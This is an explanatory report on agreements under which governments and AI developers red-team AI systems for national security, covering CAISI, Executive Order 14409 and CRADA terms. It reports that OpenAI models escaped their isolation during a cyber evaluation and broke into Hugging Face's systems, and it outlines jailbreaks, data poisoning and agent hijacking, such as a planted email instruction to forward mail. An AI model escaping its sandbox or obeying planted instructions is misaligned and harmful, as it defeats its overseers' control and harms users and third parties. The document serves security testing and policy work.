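# Agreements between governments and AI developers to red-team AI systems for national security

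## What is tested, by whom and against which threats

In July 2025, researchers at CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the researchers had combined the flaws with instructions planted in material the agent would read, creating an attack that worked about half the time.

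A red-team agreement is a written arrangement under which the owner of an AI system lets a government team attack it and then learns what the team found. The owner may be a company with a commercial model or a military programme with a drone. NIST defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, to show it what a successful attack would do and what helps its defenders. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) repeats this definition. The agreement gives the team that authority, without which much of the same work would be computer crime. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computer systems a priority for the Attorney General.

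### Security tests and capability evaluations

Agreements with the makers of large commercial models usually cover two kinds of work. A security test checks whether an attacker can subvert, deceive or misuse a system. A capability evaluation measures what a model could help someone do, such as hack a network or build a weapon, whether or not the model has flaws. OpenAI describes the two separately. When OpenAI reported its joint work with CAISI on the security of products like ChatGPT Agent, CAISI had already been evaluating its models' cyber and chemical-biological capabilities for more than a year.

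A system can pass a capability evaluation and still fail a security test. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, for example, cannot write malicious code or explain how to culture a pathogen, so a capability evaluation would find nothing dangerous. But if a patterned sheet on a lorry's roof makes the software report an empty field, it has failed a security test, and the error could mislead a commander who relies on it.

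In the reverse case, a model helps its users break into other systems without having been subverted itself. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, used Anthropic's model Claude while looking for security flaws in OpenAI's systems under the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. They reached an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. Claude did what its users wanted, so a test of Claude's own security would not have revealed a problem.

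OpenAI has since given a much larger example. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), the company ran an unreleased cyber model against a common version of the Linux operating system in October 2026. In about 30 hours, the run reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities. It also produced 948 working exploits that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, at a cost of $1,279 each. These are the company's own figures, and the purpose was to patch the flaws. Still, a model that can do this would be dangerous if attackers could use it, even if it resisted every attempt to trick it.

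The two kinds of test are linked by the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop people from misusing it. How serious it is to get past the safeguards depends on what the model can then do. An evaluator who leaves them on will partly be measuring refusals, so developers often give CAISI models with some or all safeguards removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

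A statement that a government "tested" a model is unclear unless it specifies the kind of test. NIST said in that announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but gave no breakdown. The assessment under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability. If the NSA director finds that a model exceeds a classified threshold, the model becomes a "covered frontier model", but that finding does not show whether an outsider could hijack it.

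NIST is developing written guidance along similar lines. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened draft guidance on capability evaluations for public comment on 24 November. "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what people could do without it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for incident guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still do harm.

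Unintended actions by AI systems are hard to cover with either kind of test because there may be no adversary, and a red-team agreement that covers only outside attackers would omit them. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA responded to this type of problem with ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, ExecutiveGov reported.

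### Who takes part, and what each wants

Government testing gives a developer red-teamers who know things its own staff do not. The agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026 allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government may take part. Developers also have a commercial motive, as OpenAI lists wider adoption of AI among the benefits of the work. The developer has to weigh these benefits against the risk that its trade secrets leak or that a bad result becomes public. OpenAI evidently thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, since it has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

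Fixing products is only one aim of government testers. NIST also wants officials to understand what the models can do and where international competition in AI stands. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that government researchers with access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had found an array of previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

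The agency that will use the system needs to know whether it works under attack in the place where its own people will depend on it. A company's laboratory results are weak evidence of that, and an agreement between a developer and a standards agency may not give the eventual user a say in the testing.

One contractor can be paid to fool a vehicle or sensor that another contractor built and does not want shown to be easy to fool. Research organisations also take part, sometimes with no government involved. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access that can extend to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* covers a similar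 agreement with a Polish national research institute.

Arrangements like these raise the question of what government testers are still for, which Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026. One reason to have them is their classified knowledge of what adversaries are trying to do, which private evaluators mostly lack. Their independence is a weaker reason than it first seems, because the American and British government agreements are voluntary, and AI companies can likewise restrict or drop their private evaluators.

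### The agencies and their changing names

CAISI, part of NIST in the US Department of Commerce, is the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on the May 2026 agreements. Official documents from October 2026 use Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work for the private sector comes from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directs it to help protect American companies from AI security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

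UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was the AI Safety Institute until early 2025.

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, has a centre for AI security, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA press release, 2026). The agency's director decides which models count as covered frontier models.

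DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, pays outside teams to develop new technology for the armed forces. Through its SABER programme, it is trying to build a red team for AI used on the battlefield.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the Pentagon's adoption of data and AI. The Pentagon appears as the Department of Defense in older agreements and as the Department of War in Executive Order 14409.

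Several of these bodies meet in the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agency experts that CAISI convenes for national security tests of AI. Government Technology's *Federal Task Force to Identify Implications of Evolving AI* lists the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health among its first members. Its assigned subjects include cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and radiological, chemical and biological security.

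The "super intelligence" names come from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts existing contracts from rewording. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the new term uses US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. However, the President's science adviser must propose a new legal definition, so a later agreement that relies on the statutory term could cover something different.

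CAISI's funding, leadership and openness probably matter more to a prospective partner than its name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in early November 2026 it had no permanent director. Associated Press also reported that it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House as well. Critics worry that this could lead to altered or muted findings; others think that it might bring the centre more money and influence. NIST still issues guidance on methods, but without published results an outsider cannot easily judge the testing.

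### Classes of attack

Security tests draw on a fairly stable list of attacks. How much each one matters depends on the system.

Evasion means changing what a system senses without altering the system itself. Stickers on a road sign might cause a car's camera to misread it, or changes to a digital photograph too small for a person to see might cause software to misidentify what it shows. Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, but mostly in laboratories where, as DARPA points out, they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy in the field usually has neither advantage, so laboratory success rates are weak evidence of the real danger.

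Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. For example, an attacker could add mislabelled pictures to the training images so that the finished model treats any vehicle with a certain marking as harmless. Ordinary accuracy tests may well miss this, because the model behaves normally unless the marking appears.

Model theft means copying a model without its owner's consent. An employee might take the file that contains the model, or a rival might collect a huge number of the model's answers and train an imitation on them. A thief who has the file can remove the safeguards and can also test attacks privately before using them on the original. The theft of a military model might begin with the capture of a drone carrying the model.

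A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent might answer if the user rewords the request in a way its training did not cover. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because a user who finds one can get answers to many different harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, but one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest to a stranger, and the agent follows it. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in agent hijacking, and may never find out. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists prompt injection, data poisoning and unauthorised access to tools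 among the weaknesses of AI agents.

AI developers also face ordinary software intrusion through stolen passwords, unpatched programs and badly configured servers. Hacktron got into OpenAI through Discourse, the software behind the company's community forum, and login tokens obtained there could also give access to ChatGPT and the code-hosting service GitHub. The intrusion did not require an attack on an AI model, so a team hired only to test models could miss it.

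Combinations of attacks may be the most important item on the list. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined software flaws with agent hijacking. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in 2025 that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks on AI to cause real harm in battle. Both are reasons for red teams to attack the whole system, meaning the software, sensors, vehicle and operators as well as the model.

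### Chronology

- August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute signs its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on the dating in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. These were memoranda of understanding, according to Waters, in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*.
- 17 March 2025: DARPA publicises SABER and invites proposals.
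- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- August 2026: the White House completes a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

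## Choosing the legal instrument and writing its terms

The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which record how two sides intend to cooperate and usually create few legally enforceable duties. An agency that wants firmer terms has four other instruments. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and an outside party do joint research, and the outside party receives no government money. Other transaction agreements are flexible contracts for research or prototypes and are exempt from most procurement rules. An agency can also make a research award after a public call for proposals, or sign an ordinary procurement contract.

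The table compares all five instruments under American law. Its signing times are rough estimates, because they depend on lawyers and approvals as much as on the instrument.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns results | What stays confidential | What a party can enforce | Time to sign | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOU | Each side covers its own costs | Each side normally keeps what it makes | What general secrecy law or a separate non-disclosure agreement protects | Usually nothing | Weeks | A first test with a willing developer |
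| CRADA | The partner may pay the laboratory, never the reverse | The partner keeps its own inventions and can license the laboratory's; the government keeps a licence | The partner's trade secrets; new results for up to five years, sometimes longer | The signed terms, though many require only reasonable efforts | One to several months | Joint research with a partner that needs no federal money |
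| Other transaction agreement | Usually the agency, sometimes with a share from the company | Whatever the parties negotiate | Whatever the parties negotiate, plus some statutory protection | Milestones and deliverables | A few months | Paying a company to build or harden a prototype |
| Research award after a public call | The agency | Usually the recipient, with a licence for the government | Often little, because universities expect to publish | Reports, proper spending and any agreed deliverables | Often six months or more from the call | Inventing attack methods that do not exist yet |
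| Procurement contract | The agency | The contractor usually keeps inventions; rights in data depend on who paid for the development | What the contract and classification rules cover | Delivery, deadlines and repairs | Months or longer; less for a change to an existing contract | Buying a system, or routine testing of one |

The choice usually depends on whether the agency has to pay the other side, because it cannot do so under a CRADA. In December 2025, for example, NIST announced a $20 million award to MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, for two new AI centres, according to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026). NIST could not have made that award through a CRADA. An agency that wants the power to compel repairs will normally need to pay too, since a developer that receives nothing has little reason to accept penalties.

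The categories overlap somewhat. An agency may use a public call to choose whom to fund, as DARPA did for SABER, and then sign a procurement contract or an other transaction agreement with the winner.

### MOUs and the unpublished company agreements

An MOU is quick to agree because it requires little of either side. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted OpenAI's 2024 MOU with SB-1047, a California AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision. Companies would have faced penalties for violating the bill if it had become law, but they could withdraw from a voluntary MOU without penalty.

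Britain has published some of its memoranda. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the British technology department and Google LLC agreed to cooperate for 36 months on voluntary, legally non-binding terms. It leaves procurement decisions open, and DSIT (2025) confirmed that it contains no financial commitments. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is not binding either. Under its section on technical information, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing information with UK AISI, so neither side is obliged to create one.

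One company can have several memoranda with the same government. Google DeepMind has a broad one with DSIT, and UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research MOU that provides for shared data and joint publications. The research MOU's first subjects include AI's effects on the economy and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. "The Google DeepMind agreement" could therefore mean either document, and anyone relying on it as evidence of security testing needs to check which one is meant.

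None of the texts of CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI appears to be public, so outsiders rely on announcements and press reports. NIST announced the 2024 MOUs in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The MOUs gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), a summary by ANSI, an American standards body.

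In May 2026 NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST called the 2026 documents simply "agreements", so it is unclear whether they are MOUs, CRADAs or something else.

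The announcements omit most of the terms a lawyer would look for, including how long the agreements last, who owns the results, whether CAISI may publish them, how soon it must report a flaw, and what happens to a model if the developer withdraws. The agreements may cover all of this in detail, or they may leave much of it to goodwill, as the British memoranda do.

Litigation could make related documents public. In September 2026, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued several agencies for records about the federal review of frontier models. It had filed four Freedom of Information Act requests on 7 August (Protect Democracy, supporting statement, 2026), but the agencies had produced none of the records, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The case concerns the review process, so winning it would not necessarily make the company agreements public.

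In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, CAISI still had no permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it had not passed. The centre has also changed its name twice since 2025. A partner would therefore be safer naming NIST and its successors as the party to the agreement.

### What the CRADA statute fixes

Congress created the CRADA in 1986 to help companies use the work of federal laboratories. The law (15 U.S.C. 3710a, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) therefore covers patents in detail but has almost nothing on testing.

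A laboratory may contribute staff, services, equipment, facilities and intellectual property to the joint work, but it may not give funds to a non-federal partner. The partner may contribute the same things, as well as money. It may also pay for the laboratory to hire people, who do not count towards the agency's staffing limits.

This is awkward for a red team because a developer could be paying the salaries of the people who attack its product. The statute permits it, although agencies must review their conduct rules for conflicts of interest. A cautious government laboratory would accept equipment and access to the model but pay its own testers.

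Work under a CRADA must be specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. A study of how to fool a drone's camera qualifies, but a routine check of drones the army is buying probably does not, because a CRADA cannot serve as a procurement contract. The government party must be a laboratory, which broadly means a facility that exists in substantial part for research and development. NIST and the army's research laboratories qualify, but a combat unit does not.

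The director of a government-run laboratory can sign the agreement. If the head of the agency wants a chance to reject or change it, the agreement must allow 30 days for that, and the agency must explain any rejection in writing. But laboratories that contractors run for the government, including several that work on nuclear weapons, must submit the agreement to the agency, normally with a joint work statement that sets out its purpose, scope and division of responsibilities. The agency then has 30 days to respond.

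Rights in an invention depend on whose employee made it. A partner may keep title to what its own employees invent, and normally gives the government a free, permanent licence to use it for government purposes. If a laboratory employee makes the invention, the partner can choose an exclusive licence within a field of use agreed beforehand, and the government again keeps a licence.

Suppose a NIST researcher who is testing a company's product invents a filter that stops agent hijacking. The company could obtain exclusive rights to the filter for, say, email assistants, but federal agencies could still use it. In exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, the government could require the company to license the filter to someone else.

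Developers will probably care more about secrecy than patents. The law treats information the partner brings to the project differently from information the project produces. The laboratory may not disclose a partner's trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and this ban has no expiry date. It would normally cover source code that a developer hands over for a test.

The testers' report on how to defeat that code gets weaker protection. The laboratory can choose to withhold the information for up to five years, even from Freedom of Information Act requests, if it would count as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from the partner. Whether every jailbreak or camera flaw fits that definition is open to dispute, so an agreement should state in advance that the parties will treat flaw reports as information that does.

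Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend the protection to 30 years in total, but only if the information could reasonably need that long to be commercialised. That test suits a new reactor component better than a weakness in a military drone. A flaw that is still dangerous after five years may have to be classified to stay secret, and classification has its own rules.

### NIST's consortium template

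In December 2023, NIST published a template for members of the consortium it was forming around the US AI Safety Institute. Its clauses cover the research plan, a duty to make reasonable efforts, each member's contributions, intellectual property, publication, liability and termination. They are a fair guide to what a CRADA has to settle, but the template is out of date. NIST widened the consortium's work and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, and existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in (NIST, 2026). According to its instructions to applicants, updated on 20 October 2026, NIST will provide a template to those who qualify, so a prospective member should ask for that one.

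The research plan defines the joint work. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), its general form for an agreement with one partner, includes the plan in an appendix and lists any changes to the standard terms separately. This suits a red team because the special clauses can go into the appendix and the list of changes, so the government's lawyers do not have to reread the whole agreement.

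A duty to make reasonable efforts only obliges a member to try. If a developer agrees to make reasonable efforts to supply a model by June and its engineers fall behind, the laboratory would struggle to prove a breach. Any date the test depends on, such as the date for delivering the model or booking a firing range, needs its own clause with a firm commitment.

NIST asks consortium members to contribute expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure or meeting space. A red-team agreement should be more specific and state which version of the model, how many accounts and how many hours of engineering help the developer will supply.

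Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member's CRADA must also name everyone who takes part, including temporary helpers who never deal with NIST. Anyone added later cannot start until NIST returns a signed amendment, so a team that might need a radio specialist at a day's notice should name one at the beginning.

The statute largely settles how to handle intellectual property. If there are several partners, it requires that they be able to hold licensing rights that together match those a single partner would get. But red teams mostly produce reports and attack code and may never patent anything, so their agreement should specify who can keep the attack code and use it on another company's product.

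NIST has tightened the publication terms. The amended CRADA gives members a fixed statement about the consortium and forbids them to say more about it in public. Members also need NIST's clearance before publishing an opinion article. The statement includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium." A company therefore cannot get a government test of its model by joining. Membership better suits an organisation that wants to work on methods. One of the consortium's groups, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, is studying weaknesses in language models, including their susceptibility to attack.

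NIST uses a different document, the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, for models that outsiders submit to ARIA, its programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts. This document is based on different statutes and rules out using the tests for oversight or certification.

The liability clause determines who bears a loss. A developer might want the government to promise to pay for anything the testers break, but federal agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises like this because Congress has not set aside money for them. The parties can more easily agree on what the testers may destroy and who replaces it.

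Termination clauses let a party leave a red-teaming agreement, but the testers will still hold copies of the model and know about unfixed flaws. The duties to report flaws, protect secrets, and return or delete the model should therefore continue after the agreement ends.

### The OpenMined agreement

In March 2026, CAISI used a CRADA to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit research organisation that develops open-source software for organisations to run computations together without handing over the underlying data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two are studying how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential.

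In almost any government test of a commercial model, the developer does not want the model to leave its computers, and the government may have test questions it cannot show the developer, perhaps because they reveal what it knows about a weapon. OpenMined's main software, PySyft, lets one party run an approved calculation on material that another party holds and receive only the result. With it, a government could in principle score a model on secret questions without either side copying what the other has.

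The agreement covers research on these methods, and NIST has not announced a red-team test under it. It is meant to produce voluntary standards and recommendations for evaluators. A CRADA fits this well because OpenMined contributes software and expertise, CAISI contributes staff and the problem to work on, and the government does not have to fund OpenMined. NIST's announcement does not cover the agreement's duration, publication rights or the division of rights to inventions.

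### Clauses that a red team has to add

A standard CRADA is written for partners who are building something together, so it needs further terms when a red team will be trying to break what one of them has built.

The scope should list the software versions, devices, accounts and sites the team may attack, and name what is off limits. Modern AI systems depend on other companies' services, so a team attacking the product may soon end up inside a cloud provider's network. If the agreement covers an AI agent that can act by itself, the limits have to apply to the agent's actions as well as the testers', because models can go outside their limits themselves, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

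The team also needs legal authority to attack. America's main computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to computers without authorisation. Its exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies would not obviously protect a NIST scientist, let alone a student. The system's owner should therefore give written permission that names the people, systems and dates. The owner can only give permission for what it owns, so a cloud provider must consent for itself. No private company can authorise testers to jam licensed radio signals.

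Deadlines for reporting flaws should depend on how dangerous the flaw is. A flaw that could make a drone fly into people should be reported by telephone the same day, while a minor weakness can wait for a weekly report. The clause should also specify who in government receives the findings, because they may reach offices the developer did not expect when it signed. CAISI staff, for example, now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

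The agreement should also say whether the developer must fix what the team finds. A company that takes part for free will probably refuse an open-ended duty to do so, with some reason, since a repair might cost more than the product earns. A workable compromise is to require the company to answer each report in writing by a set date, and to let the government warn affected agencies if the company declines to act. If the government is paying for the system, it should ask the company to commit to repairs.

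The publication clause is usually the hardest to agree on. Developers fear bad publicity and copycat attacks, academics need to publish, and the public has an interest in knowing whether the tests are any good. It is reasonable to delay publication for a fixed period, so that the developer can fix any flaws the tests found, and to let the developer remove trade secrets. But a research organisation should refuse to give the developer a general right of approval, which would let it suppress any result it disliked.

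The agreement should set a procedure for handling classified findings before any arise. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. A university's results are therefore easier to classify if the government paid for them. The order also forbids classifying information merely to prevent embarrassment. The agreement should identify the official who decides whether a finding is classified, the computers on which the team may store material that might be classified, and what the developer may learn if its staff have no security clearance. Without terms on what the developer may learn, the team could discover a serious flaw and be unable to tell the only people who can repair it.

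### An invented example: a reconnaissance drone

Suppose a small company has developed a drone that picks out vehicles in video. The army is interested but has not bought any. An army laboratory wants to know whether an enemy could hide lorries from the drone, and a university group specialises in such attacks. The company will lend six drones and the recognition software, the laboratory has a test range, and the university needs $300,000 to pay two researchers for a year.

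An MOU would be quickest, but the company will not hand over its software without binding secrecy terms. The army has no purchase contract to attach the test to. An other transaction agreement could pay the company to harden the drone, but that makes little sense before anyone knows what is wrong with it. The three therefore choose a CRADA, which can have more than one non-federal partner.

The laboratory cannot pay the university's $300,000 through the CRADA. The company offers to pay, but the university declines because it would then depend on the firm whose product it is attacking. The laboratory instead pays through a separate research award, under a call for proposals that is already open. Its lawyers copy the CRADA's terms on secrecy and publication into the award, because otherwise one agreement might let the university publish a result that the other forbids it to publish.

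They put the following clauses in the appendix:

1. The red team may attack the six listed drones, their ground station and version 4.2 of the recognition software. It may not attack the company's office network, its cloud provider or any equipment outside the range.
2. The company authorises the people named in the appendix to access, copy and alter the listed systems from 1 March to 31 August. The laboratory must obtain every approval for flying and radio interference before an attack that needs one.
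3. The red team will report a flaw that could injure someone on the day it finds it, and any other flaw within five working days. Reports go to the company and the laboratory at the same time.
4. The company need not fix a flaw. Within 30 days of a report it must tell the laboratory whether it will do so, and when. If it will not, the laboratory may inform any army office that uses the drone or is considering buying it.
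5. The university may publish 90 days after reporting a flaw. The company has the first 30 of those days to mark trade secrets for removal, and it may not object on other grounds.
6. If anyone suspects that a finding is classified, work on it stops until the laboratory's security officer decides. The laboratory will give the company whatever unclassified information it needs for a repair, or brief an employee who has clearance.
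7. The company bears the loss of up to two drones. Any party may leave with 30 days' notice, but clauses 3 to 6 continue to apply to flaws that the team has already found.

The lawyers argue longest over clause 4. The company worries that it could lose the sale over one bad report. The laboratory replies that it cannot keep quiet about a weakness in equipment that soldiers may use, and the company agrees once the clause gives it 30 days to respond first. The company's written consent also removes a doubt about the CRADA statute, which bans disclosure of a partner's confidential information without specifying whether the ban covers disclosure to other army offices.

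In May, the researchers find a printed pattern that hides a lorry from the drone. They tell the company and the laboratory three days later. The company answers that it will retrain the software for version 5 but will not repair version 4.2, and the laboratory passes this answer on to the army office considering the purchase.

The university then drafts a paper and, at the company's request, removes some camera settings that are trade secrets. The security officer is concerned that the pattern resembles one a foreign army is known to use. That comparison came from intelligence reports and is classified, but the pattern came from the university's own experiments with an ordinary printer. She decides that the paper can describe the pattern if it leaves out the comparison.

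The agreement still has a gap. Its appendix names a university researcher who is a foreign citizen, and American export rules may treat showing him technical data about a military drone as an export, even if he never leaves the campus. Nobody checked this before naming him, so he has to stop work while the university finds out whether he needs a licence. The team loses half its attackers for the summer.

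## Submitting a commercial model for government tests before release

A developer that wants the American government to test a commercial model before release can go to CAISI or use the process that Executive Order 14409 created. Both are voluntary. CAISI can examine several national security risks, including chemical and biological ones, on a timetable it agrees with the developer. The order covers only a model's hacking ability, but it has the NSA make a formal decision about each model and limits how long the government can have a model before other organisations get it.

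### Testing through CAISI

The developer first signs an agreement with CAISI, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have done. It then gives CAISI access to the model, often with some safeguards removed. CAISI's staff run the tests, and specialists from other agencies can take part or give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. If the testers need secret information, such as intelligence on a foreign weapons programme, they can work in a classified setting.

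CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to change and when to release the model. CAISI can also test the model again after release, which is useful because developers keep adding tools and adjusting safeguards. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that NIST said were still unreleased.

The count does not show how demanding the tests were. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber policy official quoted by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, wrote that CAISI needed to publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with. Companies still have reasons to join. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not carry out national security evaluations alone.

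The public descriptions of the agreements do not include a minimum time between handing over a model and releasing it. A developer could supply a model a week before launch, when it would be too late to fix much. An agency that drafts a new agreement should ask for a fixed period.

### Testing under Executive Order 14409

The White House order sets out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as covered. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, on which testers can compare models. The agencies consult NIST and several White House offices.
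2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials. NIST is not on the list for this decision.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
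4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

Trusted partners get a model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers get the model. Anthropic had already tried something similar. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the company held back Claude Mythos, which could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave 150 participants in cyber defence a preview.

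The 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners, not from the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and President Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying releases. The shorter access period may do that, but the order sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered. A developer could wait weeks for that decision unless the unpublished framework contains a deadline.

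Section 3(c) is the basis for calling the process voluntary. It bars agencies from treating section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" covering the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". It does not guarantee that nobody will ever need a licence, because another section preserves agencies' existing powers and the order gives companies no right to enforce any of it in court.

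The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary process can also miss risks because major developers may not take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. Developers that take part may face detailed questions about how they built and trained a model. The government would then hold a collection of sensitive files that hackers would want to steal.

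### The framework since August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to develop the benchmarks and design the framework. Stanciuc reported that a White House official said they had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

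The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He told a conference in Maryland that many conversations were taking place with the leading developers, but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. No model that has gone through it seems to have been publicly identified yet, so CAISI's 40 evaluations are a much better guide to how government testing works in practice.

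"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the developer's own service, runs a copy on government computers, or tests the security of classified networks with it. The agency already uses versions of Mythos experimentally. It is testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One.

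The NSA therefore has an interest in the same hacking abilities it must assess as a danger. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a submitted model but does not specify them. Developers should ask for written terms on whether the NSA may use a submitted model in its own operations.

The White House has told major developers that the programme will leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap because tests before release matter more for these models than for any others. If testers find a dangerous ability after launch, a company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

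### CAISI after the June restrictions

The claim that the White House had restricted CAISI comes from Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal article of 9 June 2026, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials were upset with Cairncross for exerting more influence over model testing, and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

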